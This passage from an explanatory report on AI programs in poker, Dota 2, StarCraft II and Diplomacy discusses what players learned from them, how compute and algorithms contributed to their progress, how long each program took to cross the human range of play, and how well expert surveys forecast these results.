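| 200 | 67% | 33% | 83 |

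At equilibrium, Anna should bluff more often when the bet is larger. Her strong hands win more with a larger bet, and more bluffs keep Ben from simply folding. A cautious player might instead bluff less often, because a failed bluff costs more.

Professionals use solvers to check hands they have played and to practise common situations. Nobody can memorise an exact strategy for the whole game, so players look for patterns they can apply in other hands. They can also enter an opponent's habit, such as folding too often, and have the solver calculate the best response. Poker sites generally ban solvers during play.

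A solver's advice depends on the hands and bet sizes the user enters. A person who has studied only pot-sized and all-in bets has to improvise when an opponent chooses another size. The program that lost 2,403 mbb/hand to LBR was in a similar position.

Solvers have very probably made professionals better, but no public study seems to have measured by how much. Winnings can't show the improvement, because professionals who all improve equally still break even against one another, before fees. LBR can't measure it either, because it needs the exact probability that a player would take each action with every possible hand, and a person can't give those probabilities.

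Researchers could instead compare recorded hands from before and after solvers became common. Brown and Sandholm reported that Pluribus often made the first bet in a round after calling in the previous one, which traditional poker advice treats as a mistake. The comparison could show whether professionals now do this more often, but not whether they learned it from Pluribus, because they could have found the same idea with a solver.

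### Borrowed tactics in Dota 2 and StarCraft II

The clearest example of a Dota 2 player borrowing from a program comes from one practice game in August 2017. Artour Babaev, who had lost 10–0 to OpenAI's one-against-one program, played a semi-professional who had been testing it. Babaev was ahead throughout, but the tester surprised him with a strategy learned from the program. Babaev said that another professional had once used the same strategy against him and that it was uncommon, so the program had helped spread a rare human tactic rather than inventing a new one.

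OpenAI's team also learned a rule of Dota 2 from its program's play. Syed Sumail Hassan noticed that the program cast its damaging spells from where the opponent couldn't see it. A magic wand gains charges when a nearby enemy uses a spell, but not if the spell comes from out of sight.

After OpenAI Five's match against OG, Dotabuff's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI* (2019) drew attention to the program's early buybacks. From about level nine, OpenAI Five paid to revive most of its heroes as soon as they died. When a human player buys back early and then retreats to gather gold, it usually suggests frustration. It made sense for OpenAI Five because its heroes shared gold fairly evenly and could quickly earn more. Buying back also preserved their lead in experience and meant they could always fight as a team. But Dotabuff thought the program had won mostly through correct split-second decisions,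 which are harder for people to copy.

OpenAI says that people who tested OpenAI Five as a teammate felt they had learned from it, and GamesBeat reported that players were already studying its style. Neither account gives evidence that professional play changed. OG's win at The International four months after losing to OpenAI Five doesn't show that they learned from it, because they had also won the year before.

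Researchers could check whether early buybacks spread by counting them in professional matches before and after April 2019. They would have to allow for game updates, which can change how useful a buyback is.

The evidence for StarCraft II is weaker still. In *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a forum discussion of AlphaStar's first matches, players argued about whether building more workers than usual was worthwhile. One objected that each worker beyond 16 takes two and a half minutes to earn back its cost, but thought extra workers made sense for someone who expected to lose some or planned to move them elsewhere. The discussion shows that players were interested in the idea, but not that anyone won more games by using it.

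### A rising human standard

If people improve by studying programs, the best human player of 2026 is stronger than the best of 2017, so a program that was superhuman in 2017 might not be superhuman in 2026.

In 2017, Libratus beat four specialists in two-player no-limit poker by 147 mbb/hand. Suppose today's specialists would beat those of 2017 by 100 mbb/hand. Libratus might then beat today's by only about 50, though poker margins don't add up this neatly, because one player's style may suit a particular opponent. A margin of 50 wouldn't be statistically significant even over another 120,000 hands, because the standard error would be about 40 mbb/hand.

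The same problem affects comparisons between programs. If Dong Kim improved between his matches against Libratus and ReBeL, then ReBeL faced a stronger opponent, and comparing the programs' margins against him would understate any advantage ReBeL had over Libratus.

Human progress matters less against Cepheus, because even a perfect player could win almost nothing from it. Its strategy is also fixed, so researchers could use it to measure improvement at two-player limit hold'em. If professionals in 2026 lost less to it than comparable professionals did ten years earlier, by more than luck could explain, they would be closer to perfect play.

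Dota 2 has no fixed opponent of this kind. During Arena, one of OpenAI's developers explained that OpenAI Five's knowledge would become more outdated with each new version of the game. In a rematch on the current version, the program would do worse than in 2019 even if its opponents had learned nothing from it.

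## How much of the progress came from computing power and how much from new algorithms?

Pluribus came two and a half years after Libratus and played a larger game, but its training took less than a thousandth of the computing time. Most of the progress in no-limit poker therefore came from better algorithms. OpenAI Five instead combined a known learning algorithm with an enormous amount of computation, although OpenAI later trained a stronger version using about a fifth as much. AlphaStar and Cicero fall between these cases because both also depended on records of human games.

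### What the programs cost

The table gives the computing resources for training and playing in the units the developers or their institutions used. A core hour is one processor core running for one hour, and a PFlops/s-day is the computation done in one day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. For DeepStack, AlphaStar and Cicero, the training column gives the size of the task instead of the computing resources.

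| Program | Training | During play |
|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | 900 core-years | Looks up a finished strategy |
| DeepStack | 11 million poker situations solved in advance | One graphics card |
| Libratus | About 15 million core hours | 1,400 cores |
| Pluribus | 12,400 core hours | 28 cores |
| AlphaStar | 12 agents for 44 days | One neural network, no search |
| OpenAI Five | 770 ± 50 PFlops/s-days | Five copies of a network with 159 million parameters |
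| Cicero | Dialogue model with 2.7 billion parameters, nearly 13 million messages | Repeated planning during five-minute turns |

The totals for Libratus and Pluribus come from Carnegie Mellon University. Cepheus used 900 core-years, or about 7.9 million core hours, which is roughly half as many as Libratus used. This comparison is approximate because some cores are faster than others.

Core hours don't convert reliably to PFlops/s-days because they measure how long processors ran, not how much arithmetic they did. AlphaStar's 44 days can't be converted either without knowing how many chips each agent used and how busy they were. Berner and colleagues list AlphaStar among the projects that matched or slightly exceeded OpenAI Five's scale, but they were comparing things like model size and training time, not total computation.

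Cepheus needed a large computer and a new algorithm, CFR+. According to Tammelin and colleagues, solving limit hold'em was infeasible with earlier versions of CFR.

The team also had to compress the data the calculation produced. Cepheus stored similar hands next to each other, predicted each number from earlier ones and saved only the errors. For example, if three neighbouring hands had regrets of 500, 503 and 501, it could save 500, +3 and −2, which take less space. Even with both improvements, the calculation used 4,800 processors.

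### What search added to Libratus

Libratus's blueprint took months to compute, but it was no better than the best existing program. Brown and Sandholm tested several versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their program that won the 2016 computer competition. The table gives Libratus's margins with 95% intervals. In the table, "search" means computing a new strategy during play.

| Version of Libratus | Margin (mbb/hand) |
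|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with rare actions removed in the last two rounds | 18 ± 21 |
| Search, using only bet sizes Baby Tartanian8 had prepared for | 59 ± 28 |
| Full search, as used against the professionals | 63 ± 28 |

Full search improved the result by 71 mbb/hand over the blueprint alone, with an interval of about ±32 if the tests were independent. That gain was large by the standards of the competition, where Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two closest rivals by 12 and 24 mbb/hand.

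Removing rare actions also helped, because many were left over from calculations that hadn't converged. But it made the program more predictable and so easier for an adaptive opponent to exploit. Full search still scored 45 mbb/hand better than this version.

Libratus did almost as well against Baby Tartanian8 when it used only bet sizes its opponent had prepared for. Most of the gain therefore came from playing its cards better, not from confusing its opponent with unusual bets.

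The test probably overstates the value of search somewhat. The blueprint was coarse in the last two rounds, where Libratus always searched, so a blueprint designed to play without search might have done better with the same computing power. Search also used 1,400 cores during play, so the two versions compared didn't use equal computing power.

Extra computation during play doesn't help unless the algorithm uses it well. In one of Brown and Sandholm's earlier experiments, unsafe search made a strategy almost ten times as exploitable. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* describes a similar problem with a search that stops partway through the game. A program that assumed its opponent would always follow the blueprint after that point did worse than one that just rounded unusual bets with Claudico's formula. Search became useful when the opponent could choose among several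 strategies.

### Pluribus for $144

Pluribus used this kind of limited search, so it could use a much coarser blueprint. Libratus had used about 1,200 times as many core hours for training as Pluribus, and 50 times as many cores during play. *Let's Read*, an online commentary, quotes the Pluribus paper's estimate that training would cost about $144 on rented computers. At the same price per core hour, Libratus's training would have cost about $174,000.

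Noam Brown said of Pluribus, "I don't think anybody thought it would be that cheap," in *Life Isn't Chess*, an article from the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, whose machine had run Libratus. In a later lecture at Stanford, he said that Pluribus would have been possible 20 years earlier if people had known how to build it. That may be true of the processing time, but training used up to 512 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary server had two decades earlier.

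The 1,200-fold difference is only a rough measure of algorithmic progress. Pluribus and Libratus played different games, and nobody has shown that they were equally strong relative to the best specialists in each. Libratus's developers also had a supercomputer available, so they may have used more computation than their methods needed. But Pluribus beat professionals as a group with far less hardware, so more computing power can't explain its success.

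### Does search replace 100,000 times as much training?

In the Stanford lecture, Brown showed a graph of how a poker program's exploitability fell as it sorted hands into more buckets, and compared the number of buckets to the number of parameters in a neural network. Using 100 times as many buckets cut exploitability by about half, while adding search cut it by a factor of about seven. Extending the line, he estimated that a program without search would have to be about 100,000 times as large to match one with search.

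Brown said he had spent the first three or four years of his doctorate making his programs about 100 times as large. He said researchers had neglected search because the annual competition limited computation during play, search made experiments more expensive, and most people didn't expect it to help as much as it did.

Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides, attributes what appears to be the same graph to the 2017 paper on subgame solving. The closest match in that paper is an experiment on a three-round version of hold'em, with these results in mbb/hand:

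| Buckets in the last round | Exploitability without search | Exploitability with safe search |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 685 | 117 |
| 2,000 | 465 | 86 |
| 20,000 | 346 | 73 |

Increasing the number of buckets 100-fold, from 200 to 20,000, cuts exploitability roughly in half. Adding search while keeping 200 buckets cuts it by a factor of 5.9, or about two and a half halvings. If each halving takes 100 times as many buckets, matching search would take 100²·⁵, or about 100,000, times as many. This reproduces Brown's estimate, but it is an extrapolation, since the largest increase measured in this experiment was 100-fold.

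The line also can't continue indefinitely. According to Brown and Sandholm, the last round has only about 55 million different situations for each sequence of bets. A program with 55 million buckets could treat every situation separately, and with enough computation its exploitability would approach zero. A program with 20,000 buckets would therefore need at most about 2,800 times as many to match search, whereas extending the line gives about 30,000 times as many, or 600 million.

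In a two-round game from the same paper, a much smaller increase, to 150 times as many buckets, more than made up for the lack of search. A program with 30,000 buckets and no search had an exploitability of 41 mbb/hand, compared with 49 for one with 200 buckets and search.

These experiments still support Brown's broader point that search can replace a lot of preparation. They may understate the value of search in the full game, because more buckets wouldn't have helped Claudico respond to unusual bets. But the 100,000-fold figure is an extrapolation from one simplified game, and it refers to the number of buckets, not training time. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, which accompanies a podcast interview with Brown, puts the general advantage of computing during use at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

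Brown found a similar multiple in Go. He put the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero about 2,000 Elo points above the same program without search, and estimated that doubling the model and its training adds about 120 points. Closing the gap would take almost 17 doublings, or a factor of about 100,000. This estimate also assumes that the trend continues far beyond the tested range.

### Scale in Dota 2

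OpenAI trained OpenAI Five with PPO, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. Berner and colleagues say the key to its success was scaling up existing methods. At the peak, 1,536 graphics processors updated the network, using nearly 3 million time steps of play in each batch. OpenAI Five's batches were 50 to 150 times as large as AlphaGo's, its model was 20 times as large, and its training took 25 times as long.

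OpenAI Five's total of 770 PFlops/s-days overstates how much computing the final method needed. OpenAI later trained a network called Rerun from scratch, using the final version of the game, the network design and the training settings from the start. Rerun used only 150 ± 5 PFlops/s-days and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 20 TrueSkill points, so Rerun must have caught up with OpenAI Five before the end of its training.

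Berner and colleagues say Rerun took two months, although the dates they give are only 25 days apart. The discrepancy affects estimates of how fast Rerun trained but not the comparison of total computation.

Much of the other 620 PFlops/s-days went to working out what to train and adapting to changes in the game. OpenAI couldn't have started with Rerun, because it didn't yet know the final settings. Surgery also saved computation. Twenty restarts that each used as much computation as Rerun would have taken 3,000 PFlops/s-days, almost four times OpenAI Five's total, though OpenAI would probably have made fewer changes if each had required a restart.

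### Eight times the batch

In small experiments, OpenAI also compared batches of about 123,000 time steps with batches of 983,000, the size it used for Rerun. The larger batches needed eight times as much hardware but reached a TrueSkill rating of 175 only about 2.5 times as fast.

If training with the smaller batch took 100 days on 100 processors, or 10,000 processor-days, the larger batch would take 40 days on 800 processors, or 32,000 processor-days. OpenAI would get the same program 60 days earlier but use 3.2 times as much computation. This can be worthwhile for a project that might otherwise take years, even though it uses computation less efficiently.

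The experiment covered only early training, and the version that beat OG had a rating of 254. Berner and colleagues suspect that larger batches help more at higher skill levels, because the speedup grew as the program improved. They also didn't adjust the learning rate for each batch size, which may have limited the speedup from larger batches.

Training also depended on fresh data. Learning from games played by a version of the network that was only a few minutes out of date slowed training significantly. Using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the network from learning to play competently. Much of OpenAI's engineering therefore went into supplying the processors with fresh games. Without that work, adding processors would have helped much less.

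OpenAI Five also depended on human knowledge, even though it didn't learn from recorded games. The team's shaped rewards and hand-written rules probably saved a lot of computation.

### Human games

AlphaStar got more of its knowledge from people. Imitating recorded games alone gave it a rating of about 3,700, and league training raised its average to about 6,050.

AlphaStar gained roughly 70 rating points a day over its first 27 days in the league, but only 20 to 30 a day over the next 17. More computation could have raised its rating further, but these figures don't show that it would have reached the level of the best professionals.

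Unlike OpenAI, DeepMind also let the part of AlphaStar that estimated who was winning see the whole game during training, including units hidden from the part that chose actions. This made its estimates of whether an action had helped more accurate. Berner and colleagues report that this method improved AlphaStar's training and suggest trying it in Dota 2.

DORA's poor results among people showed that more self-play couldn't replace human games in Diplomacy. Brown said at Stanford that his team chose the game partly because they thought scaling up existing methods wouldn't be enough.

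The benefit of human games depended on the algorithm, though. Starting DORA's method from a network trained on human games helped only slightly. piKL, the method used in Diplodocus and Cicero, kept programs close to human play throughout training and brought a larger improvement.

### What the missing tests leave unknown

Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they chose many details of OpenAI Five, including some large ones, for historical reasons or after preliminary tests, without full ablations (tests that remove one part of a system to see how much worse it performs). It is therefore unclear whether a different learning algorithm would have done as well with the same computation, or whether a league like AlphaStar's would have fixed the weakness that one team exploited ten times in a row.

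Rerun doesn't answer these questions, because it kept the final design and changed only the training history. The Baby Tartanian8 tests come closer to an ablation, but they don't show how the blueprint alone would have done against the four professionals. A useful test for Cicero would keep its planning the same and vary the size of its language model in games with people, which could show how much a larger model improves negotiation.

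Even a full set of ablations might not divide the credit neatly between algorithms and computing power. Suppose a new algorithm gains nothing on an old computer, the old algorithm gains nothing on a new computer, and the new algorithm on the new computer gains 50 mbb/hand. Removing either improvement loses the whole gain, so each seems to account for all of the progress. Cepheus was close to this case, because solving limit hold'em took both CFR+ and 900 core-years.

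## How long did each crossing take, and did forecasters expect it?

AlphaStar reached StarCraft II's top league after 44 days of league training, but Korzekwa, writing for the research project AI Impacts, estimates that AI took about 21 years to cross the human range in StarCraft. The figures differ so much because they are measured from different starting points. In 2016, machine learning researchers expected programs to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker by about 2019, which is roughly what happened. They also expected programs to match the best StarCraft II players by about 2021, but nobody has yet shown that a program can.

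### Dates for each game

Most of the dates in the table are ranges, because a match shows how good a program is on the day but not when it first became that good. Each range starts with the first result that might qualify and ends with the first that clearly does. The "still weak" column gives the latest good evidence that the leading programs were weaker than competent amateurs. Where that column has only "before", earlier programs don't seem to have well-documented results against people.

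| Game | Still weak | Expert | Superhuman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em, two players | 2002 | 2003–2008 | 2008–2015 |
| No-limit hold'em, two players | Before 2015 | 2015–2016 | January 2017 |
| No-limit hold'em, six players | Before 2019 | 2019 | Not shown (claimed 2019) |
| StarCraft | 2017–2018 | December 2018 to summer 2019 | Not shown (claimed 2018) |
| Dota 2, five a side | May 2018 | June–October 2018 | Not shown (claimed April 2019) |
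| Diplomacy without messages | Before 2020 | 2020 | Not shown |
| Diplomacy with negotiation | Before 2022 | August–October 2022 | Not shown |

Estimates vary most for limit hold'em. Expert play began with either PsOpti1 in 2003 or Polaris in 2008. The step from expert to superhuman play took 12 years if PsOpti1 counts as expert and only Cepheus as superhuman, but it could be much shorter under other definitions. In two-player no-limit hold'em, Libratus won less than two years after Claudico lost.

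Dota 2 programs went from weak to expert in one to five months, depending on whether the early games with many restrictions count. StarCraft programs took 14 to 21 months to do the same, counting from October 2017, when Song Byung-gu easily beat four of the best programs.

Only the two-player poker games have a date when AI became superhuman. In the other games, testing often stopped too early to tell, so "not shown" doesn't mean that the programs fell short. OpenAI retired its Dota 2 program within weeks of beating OG, and DeepMind moved on from StarCraft without a formal match against a world champion.

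### The 21-year estimate for StarCraft

Korzekwa's estimate runs from 1998, when the original StarCraft came out, to December 2018, when AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, but both endpoints are uncertain.

StarCraft came with a computer opponent in 1998, but Korzekwa doesn't count it because it could see what other players were doing. Korzekwa still uses 1998 as the start date, on the impression that someone could probably have written a program by then that played fairly and beat a person who had just learned the game. This impression comes from private discussions with people who write tournament bots, not from a known result, and Korzekwa calls it uncertain. If nobody wrote such a program until 2009, when fans released the interface that most researchers used, the crossing began that year and took about nine years.

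Korzekwa (2020) calls the endpoint "high professional" play in its summary and "superhuman" play in its table, and the later copy, last updated in March 2021, keeps both labels. The text supports only the first, since it says the win over MaNa doesn't imply that AlphaStar was the stronger player in general. If the endpoint is superhuman play, the crossing had taken 28 years by 2026 and wasn't known to be complete. That figure would be misleading, because no one seems to have made a comparable attempt since 2019.

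The estimate also spans two different games. The early bots played the original StarCraft, while AlphaStar played StarCraft II. Liu wrote in 2021 that no bot could yet beat professionals at the original game, so an estimate for that game alone would still have had no end date.

Even if both dates are right, progress was very uneven. Programs would have taken about 19 years to get from beginner level to somewhere below strong casual players, then little more than a year to reach MaNa's level, so an average rate over the whole period would describe neither stage well.

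### Where the clock starts

AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists similar estimates for chess, Go, English draughts and diagnosing an eye disease, but none for poker, Dota 2 or Diplomacy. The starting point matters just as much for those last three games.

Mike Caro's ORAC was the first poker program with a claim to human-level play. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, it reportedly beat professional-level opponents in private tests in 1983, then mostly lost to world champions at the 1984 World Series of Poker. Nobody officially documented its performance, and the private results are hard to reconcile with Poki's heavy losses to an expert almost two decades later. ORAC is therefore better evidence of when people started trying to match human players than of how well their programs played.

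The table compares three starting points. The endpoints are at different levels, because only Cepheus was clearly superhuman.

| Clock starts with | Limit hold'em, to Cepheus (January 2015) | StarCraft, to AlphaStar Final (summer 2019) | Dota 2, to the OG match (April 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 31 years (ORAC, 1984) | 21 years (possible bot, 1998) | 23 months (one-against-one tests, May 2017) |
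| First serious research effort | 23 years (Alberta, 1992) | 9 years (first AIIDE competition, 2010) | 11 months (five-a-side tests, May 2018) |
| Run of the winning method | 68.5 days | 44 days | About 10 months |

The first two figures for Dota 2 are minimums, because they count from OpenAI's earliest dated tests, and work must have begun before then. They also leave out any scripted programs that other people wrote.

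Rerun, which OpenAI trained from scratch with the final settings, took at most two months to overtake the version that had beaten OG. The crossing in Dota 2 therefore took almost two years, ten months or no more than two months, depending on how it is measured. Rerun was that fast only because OpenAI had already learned from the longer run what to train.

AlphaStar's 44 days of league training cover only its climb through the top of the human range, because it had already passed most active players by imitating human games. Cepheus started from scratch, but its 68.5-day run followed years of work on the algorithm.

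The bottom row of the table therefore shows how long training takes once people know which methods work, while the upper rows mostly show how long it took to find those methods. The 21 years for StarCraft cover a field's history, whereas the ten months for Dota 2 cover only one project's training time. If both counts start with the first serious research, the gap narrows to nine years for StarCraft against one or two for Dota 2.

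### What researchers expected in 2016

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results. The survey covered 32 specific tasks and asked each researcher when AI would be able to do four of them. None of the tasks involved Dota 2 or Diplomacy, so the survey can't show whether researchers expected those results.

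AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording. The StarCraft task required a program to win at least half its games against the best StarCraft II players. The program would receive the game as video of the screen, a condition that the published paper's description leaves out. The poker task was to "play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker".

Survey respondents estimated when each task would be feasible, meaning that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. Half of them gave the number of years until the chance of feasibility reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The table shows the median answers as dates.

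| Task | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Chance by mid-2026 (other respondents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 | 70% |
| World Series of Poker | 2017 | 2019 | Late 2021 | 70% |

The two groups disagreed about the same events. For StarCraft, people who gave dates put the chance of AI reaching the milestone by 2026 at 90%, while people who gave probabilities put it at 70%. The gap was wider for poker, where the first group gave a 90% chance within five and a half years and the second gave 70% within ten.

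The forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. Pluribus's results appeared in July 2019, almost exactly when the median answer gave AI a 50% chance of reaching the poker milestone. Grace and colleagues instead fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves across both groups. This gave 3.6 years for poker, or early 2020, and six years for StarCraft, or 2022.

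Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reanalysed the 2016 answers by taking the median of the numbers that define each person's curve. This gave a date of mid-2021 for poker, about two years after Pluribus. Researchers can therefore look accurate or somewhat pessimistic about poker, depending on how their answers are combined. Only 37 people answered the poker question and 24 the StarCraft one, so a few different respondents could also have moved the dates.

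### Have the events happened?

Zhang and colleagues count Pluribus as meeting the poker milestone, and Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that all three of his judges agreed. This is reasonable but not certain, because World Series players keep their winnings from hand to hand and are eliminated when they run out of chips, while Pluribus started every hand with the same number of chips. Nobody has shown that it could play a whole tournament at that level.

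The wording also doesn't set a clear standard. Someone can win a poker tournament with luck and fairly ordinary play, so "well enough to win" might describe thousands of people. If the phrase means having a better chance than any human entrant, Pluribus's roughly even result against Linus Loeliger doesn't meet that standard.

If Pluribus did meet the milestone, the task was probably feasible somewhat earlier. The survey asked when a leading lab could build such a program within a year, and Pluribus's developers built it before publishing the results. The 2019 forecast would therefore be slightly late rather than exactly right.

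There is a stronger case that the StarCraft milestone wasn't met. AlphaStar's ladder ratings were well below those of the best players, and even in its informal wins over Joona "Serral" Sotala, it received data about the game instead of a video of the screen. Zhang and colleagues also judge that AlphaStar didn't beat the very best players, but they mistakenly say it used video input. They also put the top 0.15% of the European ladder at roughly 1,000 players, when it was about 135.

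A well-funded lab might have been able to meet the condition within a year at some point since 2019, although none has publicly done so. Survey respondents were told to ignore whether a lab would choose to try, but graders can see only what labs have published, so "not shown" is a safer verdict than "false".

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, a 2023 post from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, counts poker as achieved and StarCraft as not achieved. It grades the survey answers with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The surveyed researchers scored 0.21 over all 32 tasks.

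The poker forecast did very well by this measure. It was at 90% at the post's cut-off, so it scored 0.1², or 0.01. The StarCraft forecast was at 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The author revised the StarCraft verdict in March 2023, but this can't have changed the overall score.

The ten-year forecasts could also be scored by October 2026. The respondents who gave a 70% chance for each task score 0.09 for poker and, if the lack of a public result counts as failure, 0.49 for StarCraft. Their average is 0.29, slightly worse than answering 50% to both. Two questions are far too few to judge a group of forecasters, and the average would be 0.09 if StarCraft counted as a success.

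The same post found that AI had progressed faster than researchers expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in robotics and game playing. Part of the apparent delay in StarCraft may have come from labs losing interest in the game.

### Later surveys and forecasts

Zhang and colleagues ran another survey, mostly in September and October 2019. They left out the poker question because they considered the milestone met, and StarCraft wasn't on the list for new respondents. They asked when tasks would be "achieved and made public" rather than when they would be feasible. Forecasts of that kind are easier to grade, but respondents also have to consider whether a lab will choose to do the task.

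AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the original questions almost unchanged. The table gives the dates by which the median respondent saw a 50% chance of AI reaching each milestone. The 2022 figures are from Alexander.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Public result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 2021 (5 years away) | 2025 (3 years away) | Not shown |
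| World Series of Poker | 2019 (3 years away) | 2027 (5 years away) | Probably met in 2019 |

Alexander gives 2020 as the first StarCraft date, but the median answer was five years from mid-2016, or 2021, which is the year he gives for other tasks with the same median.

In 2022, three years after Pluribus, researchers still expected the poker milestone to take five more years. Some may not have known about Pluribus, or may have been confused by a question about something that had already happened. Others may have taken the question's mention of the World Series of Poker literally and thought of a full tournament.

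Alexander thinks confusion is not the whole explanation, because respondents to the same survey were also wrong about tasks AI had not yet done. His judges decided that ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, could do five of these tasks, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. He suggests that researchers may pick a number of years to convey how hard a task sounds, regardless of when they are asked. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast moved three years later, half the shift that would have occurred if researchers had kept giving the same number of years.

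The two game forecasts don't fit this explanation well. The StarCraft forecast moved two years closer and the poker forecast two years further away, although poker had the stronger result. Some of this movement could be chance, because so few people answered each question in 2016.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and collected about 250 estimates for each task, far more than the previous survey. It repeated all 32 original tasks, including any that AI had already done. On average, the date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of doing a task was a year earlier than in 2022. They expected six tasks, including wiring a new home and proving publishable theorems, to take more than ten years, but neither poker nor StarCraft was among them.

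Prediction platforms offer a different kind of forecast because they record how often their users are right. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a site that gives more weight to people with better records. Metaculus's forecasts beat a simple rule based on how often similar events had happened, by 1.25 points over all questions and 0.88 points over the 56 questions about AI. The margin may have been smaller for AI because those questions were harder. The analysis covers many kinds of AI progress together, so it doesn't show how well the site predicted results in these four games.
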